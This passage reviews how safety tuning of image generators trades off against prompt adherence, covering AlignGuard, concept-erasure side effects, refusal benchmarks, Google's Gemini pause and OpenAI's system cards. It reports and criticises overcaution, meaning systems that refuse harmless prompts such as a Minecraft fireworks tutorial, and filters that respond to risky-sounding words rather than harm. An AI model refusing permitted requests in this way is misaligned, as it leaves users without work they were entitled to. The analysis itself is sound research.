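loss = D(safe over unsafe, unsafe prompt) + D(safe over unsafe, safe prompt)

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the part with the unsafe prompt encourages images that do not respect the prompt and could damage the generator's other abilities. The part with the safe prompt trains the generator to follow prompts as usual, because the safe picture matches that prompt better.

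The adherence lesson helped with both aims. Without it, the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 32.32 to 30.78, and the share of unsafe images for harmful prompts rose from 7 to 16 per cent. When Liu and colleagues used a plain black image as the winner, to imitate a refusal, 21 per cent of images were unsafe and the CLIP score fell to 31.22. A safe picture with a similar layout probably works better because the two images then differ mainly in the harmful part.

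AlignGuard uses the same loss that Diffusion-DPO uses to learn from people's choices in Pick-a-Pic. Its data and its rule for picking the winners make it a safety method. However, *VCE* (2025) reports that using direct preference optimisation for safety without modification can make training unstable in systems that produce images token by token.

### What ordinary prompts lose

Liu and colleagues compared several safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used two automatic detectors to check images made from harmful prompts for unsafe content, and the CLIP score to measure how well images matched 3,000 ordinary captions. UCE is another method for removing concepts.

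| Method | Unsafe images | CLIP score on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 33.52 |
| UCE | 33% | 32.01 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 27% | 32.24 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 22% | 29.61 |
| AlignGuard | 7% | 32.32 |

Every method made ordinary images match their captions less well. Erased Stable Diffusion lost 3.9 points, nearly twice the 2.1-point gap between the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the much stronger SDXL. AlignGuard lost 1.2 points. The detectors flagged 7 per cent of its images, which is close to the lowest figure they could give, since they flagged 6 per cent of images even for ordinary captions.

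The comparison probably favours AlignGuard, which Liu and colleagues designed. The rival methods broke down when used to remove all 723 concepts, so the researchers used them to remove only seven broad category names, such as "violence". The CLIP score also often misses swapped colours and wrong positions, so the real loss of prompt adherence could be larger or smaller than the table shows.

Even within AlignGuard, the safer version followed prompts somewhat less closely. The method trains a small add-on for each of seven categories of harm, then merges the add-ons. Averaging them gave a CLIP score of 33.40, almost the same as the untuned model's, but 14 per cent of images were unsafe. The merging method Liu and colleagues chose halved the unsafe share but lowered the CLIP score by another 1.1 points.

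An average over thousands of captions can hide serious damage to a few subjects. Researchers often study this by erasing harmless concepts, which makes the side effects easier to see. In *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), models with the concept "koala" erased could no longer draw a tree kangaroo accurately. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) shows that erasing "Van Gogh" can also affect pictures of churches or in the style of Picasso, though the damage varies between methods.

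Erasure can also harm subjects unrelated to the target. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), erasing the English springer, a breed of dog, mostly hurt closely related concepts. But pictures of oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells) got worse whichever concept the researchers erased. Before any erasure, the generator drew these two correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 100 per cent for the others. Abilities that are already weak may therefore be the easiest to lose. These experiments tested objects and styles, but if the same is true of counting and spatial relations, safety tuning could worsen the most common adherence errors.

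*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that erasing a concept can cause errors that look just like ordinary failures to follow the prompt. Erasing "red car" affected pictures of a red bus. With "couch" erased, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant. Attributes leak in the same way in untuned generators, and the paper reports that the usual tests of concept erasure don't detect this leakage.

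### Harmless requests refused

When a model refuses a harmless request, the user gets none of the details she asked for. To measure how often this happens, Cheng and colleagues built a set of 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky, covering subjects such as violence, privacy and copyright. FLUX1.1-Pro and DALL·E 3 both refused one prompt for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game Minecraft.

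They tested systems on up to 1,800 of these prompts and on 1,785 harmful ones. In the table, a safe response to a harmful prompt is either a refusal or an image that at least two of three vision-language models judged harmless.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
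| DALL·E 3 through the developer interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |

Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.90 between refusing harmless prompts and responding safely to harmful ones, and call this a fundamental trade-off. Their results suggest a looser one. Through the developer interface, DALL·E 3 refused fewer harmless prompts than FLUX1.1-Pro or Imagen 3 and also responded safely to harmful ones more often. They credit its text filter, which uses a language model to interpret the request, so a better filter can apparently reduce both kinds of error.

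The refusal rates are much higher than users would see with everyday requests, because the researchers kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused. They also ran FLUX1.1-Pro at its lowest safety tolerance. These systems date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

The type of filter affects which requests a system refuses. FLUX1.1-Pro, which checks finished images, refused 86.5 per cent of the harmless prompts about violence but only 3 per cent of those about public information on organisations. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 34 per cent of the harmless violence prompts and 91 per cent of the ones about organisations. On illegal activities, FLUX1.1-Pro refused 72.5 per cent of harmless prompts but only 58.4 per cent of harmful ones, so its filter was clearly responding to something other than harm.

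Cheng and colleagues also had a language model reword harmless prompts before generation, which reduced refusals but often changed the request. For prompts about illegal activities, Imagen 3's refusals fell from 48 to 2 per cent, but only 44 per cent of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning. Imagen 3 had accepted 52 per cent of the original prompts, so rewording might leave fewer users with the picture they meant. A count of refusals would still show a large improvement, and so might an adherence test that compared each image with the reworded prompt instead of the original.

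### Google's pause of Gemini's images of people

Tuning for one purpose can override what users ask for, as happened in February 2024 with the Gemini app's image generator, which Google had launched about three weeks earlier. Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures with people of various ethnicities, and Google stopped it from generating images of people, as Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported.

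Raghavan (2024), writing for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that the company had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. Google had also tuned it to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. The second kind of tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

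The diversity tuning is closer to guessing user intent than to safety tuning. A prompt for football players doesn't specify their ethnicity, so the system has to choose, and a varied group is a reasonable default. But a default should apply only to details the prompt leaves open. Raghavan wrote that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that, and that prompts about particular historical settings should get accurate pictures. A historical setting often implies details the prompt doesn't state, just as "a cherry tree in winter" implies bare branches.

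The refusals were the same kind of error that Cheng and colleagues later measured. Google didn't publish figures for either problem, so the episode shows that such tuning can override a prompt but not how often it did.

### Harm labels in preference data

Some preference models also combine prompt following with safety. The problems Xu and colleagues wanted ImageReward to fix included toxic and biased content, poor prompt adherence, malformed bodies and unattractive style. Annotators flagged problematic prompts and considered harmlessness when rating the images, but ImageReward learned only from their overall ranking.

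An ImageReward score may include a judgement about harm that nobody can separate from the rest. For example, if annotators ranked bloody images lower, a user who asks for a realistic painting of a historical battle could find that the score favours one with no casualties, even though a safety policy might allow bloody images. The score also can't replace a safety rule, because an image with some harmful content could still score well if it is attractive and follows the prompt closely. VisionReward gives its safety questions their own weights, so their effect on the score is visible.

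*Arena-T2I Hard* removed sexual and other unsafe prompts, and prompts containing personal information, from the pool that supplied both its test and training prompts. This makes a checklist reward safer to use, because training never rewards the generator for meeting every detail of a harmful request. But a generator that gets better at following ordinary prompts might also get better at following harmful ones, and the experiments didn't test for this.

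Tests of preference models have the same gap. Hu and colleagues list "safety- and bias-sensitive preferences" only as a possible extension of Multimodal RewardBench 2. A scorer's accuracy on this benchmark therefore doesn't show whether the scorer would favour a harmful image over a harmless one.

### How OpenAI separates the two

OpenAI treats prompt following as a capability of the image model and handles safety mainly through checks around the model. The introduction to the *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card lists instruction following among the model's improvements, then turns to the "safety stack". The ChatGPT Images 2.5 launch announcement refers readers to the system card for safety evaluations.

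The Images 2.5 card describes checks at several stages. A language model first decides whether a request breaks OpenAI's policies. A separate model that can reason about text and images then checks everything that goes into the image generator, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI also filters harmful material out of the training data, so some safety measures apply to the generator itself.

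OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The table shows the results for Sunburst, one of the two Images 2.5 models, and for Images 2.0.

| Outcome | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 Sunburst |
|---|---|---|
| Safe image | 75.2% | 77.0% |
| Blocked, with no image shown | 23.1% | 21.9% |
| Unsafe image shown | 1.64% | 1.09% |

The fall in unsafe images could be due to chance. The results also differed widely between types of harm, which the overall figures don't show. Sunburst produced a safe image 87.7 per cent of the time for prompts about hate, but only 10.4 per cent of the time for sexual prompts, 89.1 per cent of which it blocked.

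If a prompt asks for something OpenAI's policy forbids and the image leaves it out, the image counts as a success for safety, but an adherence test might count it as a failure. The card doesn't report how closely the safe images matched the permitted parts of their prompts.

The Images 2.5 card also gives no refusal rate for harmless prompts and no score for prompt adherence. A stricter filter could lower the share of unsafe images shown while refusing more ordinary requests, and the card's tests wouldn't detect those refusals. OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a new system card for that model covering capabilities as well as safety evaluations. To show how safety measures affect harmless requests, a developer would need to run the same harmless prompts with and without those measures, and publish both the refusals and how closely the remaining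 images follow the prompts.
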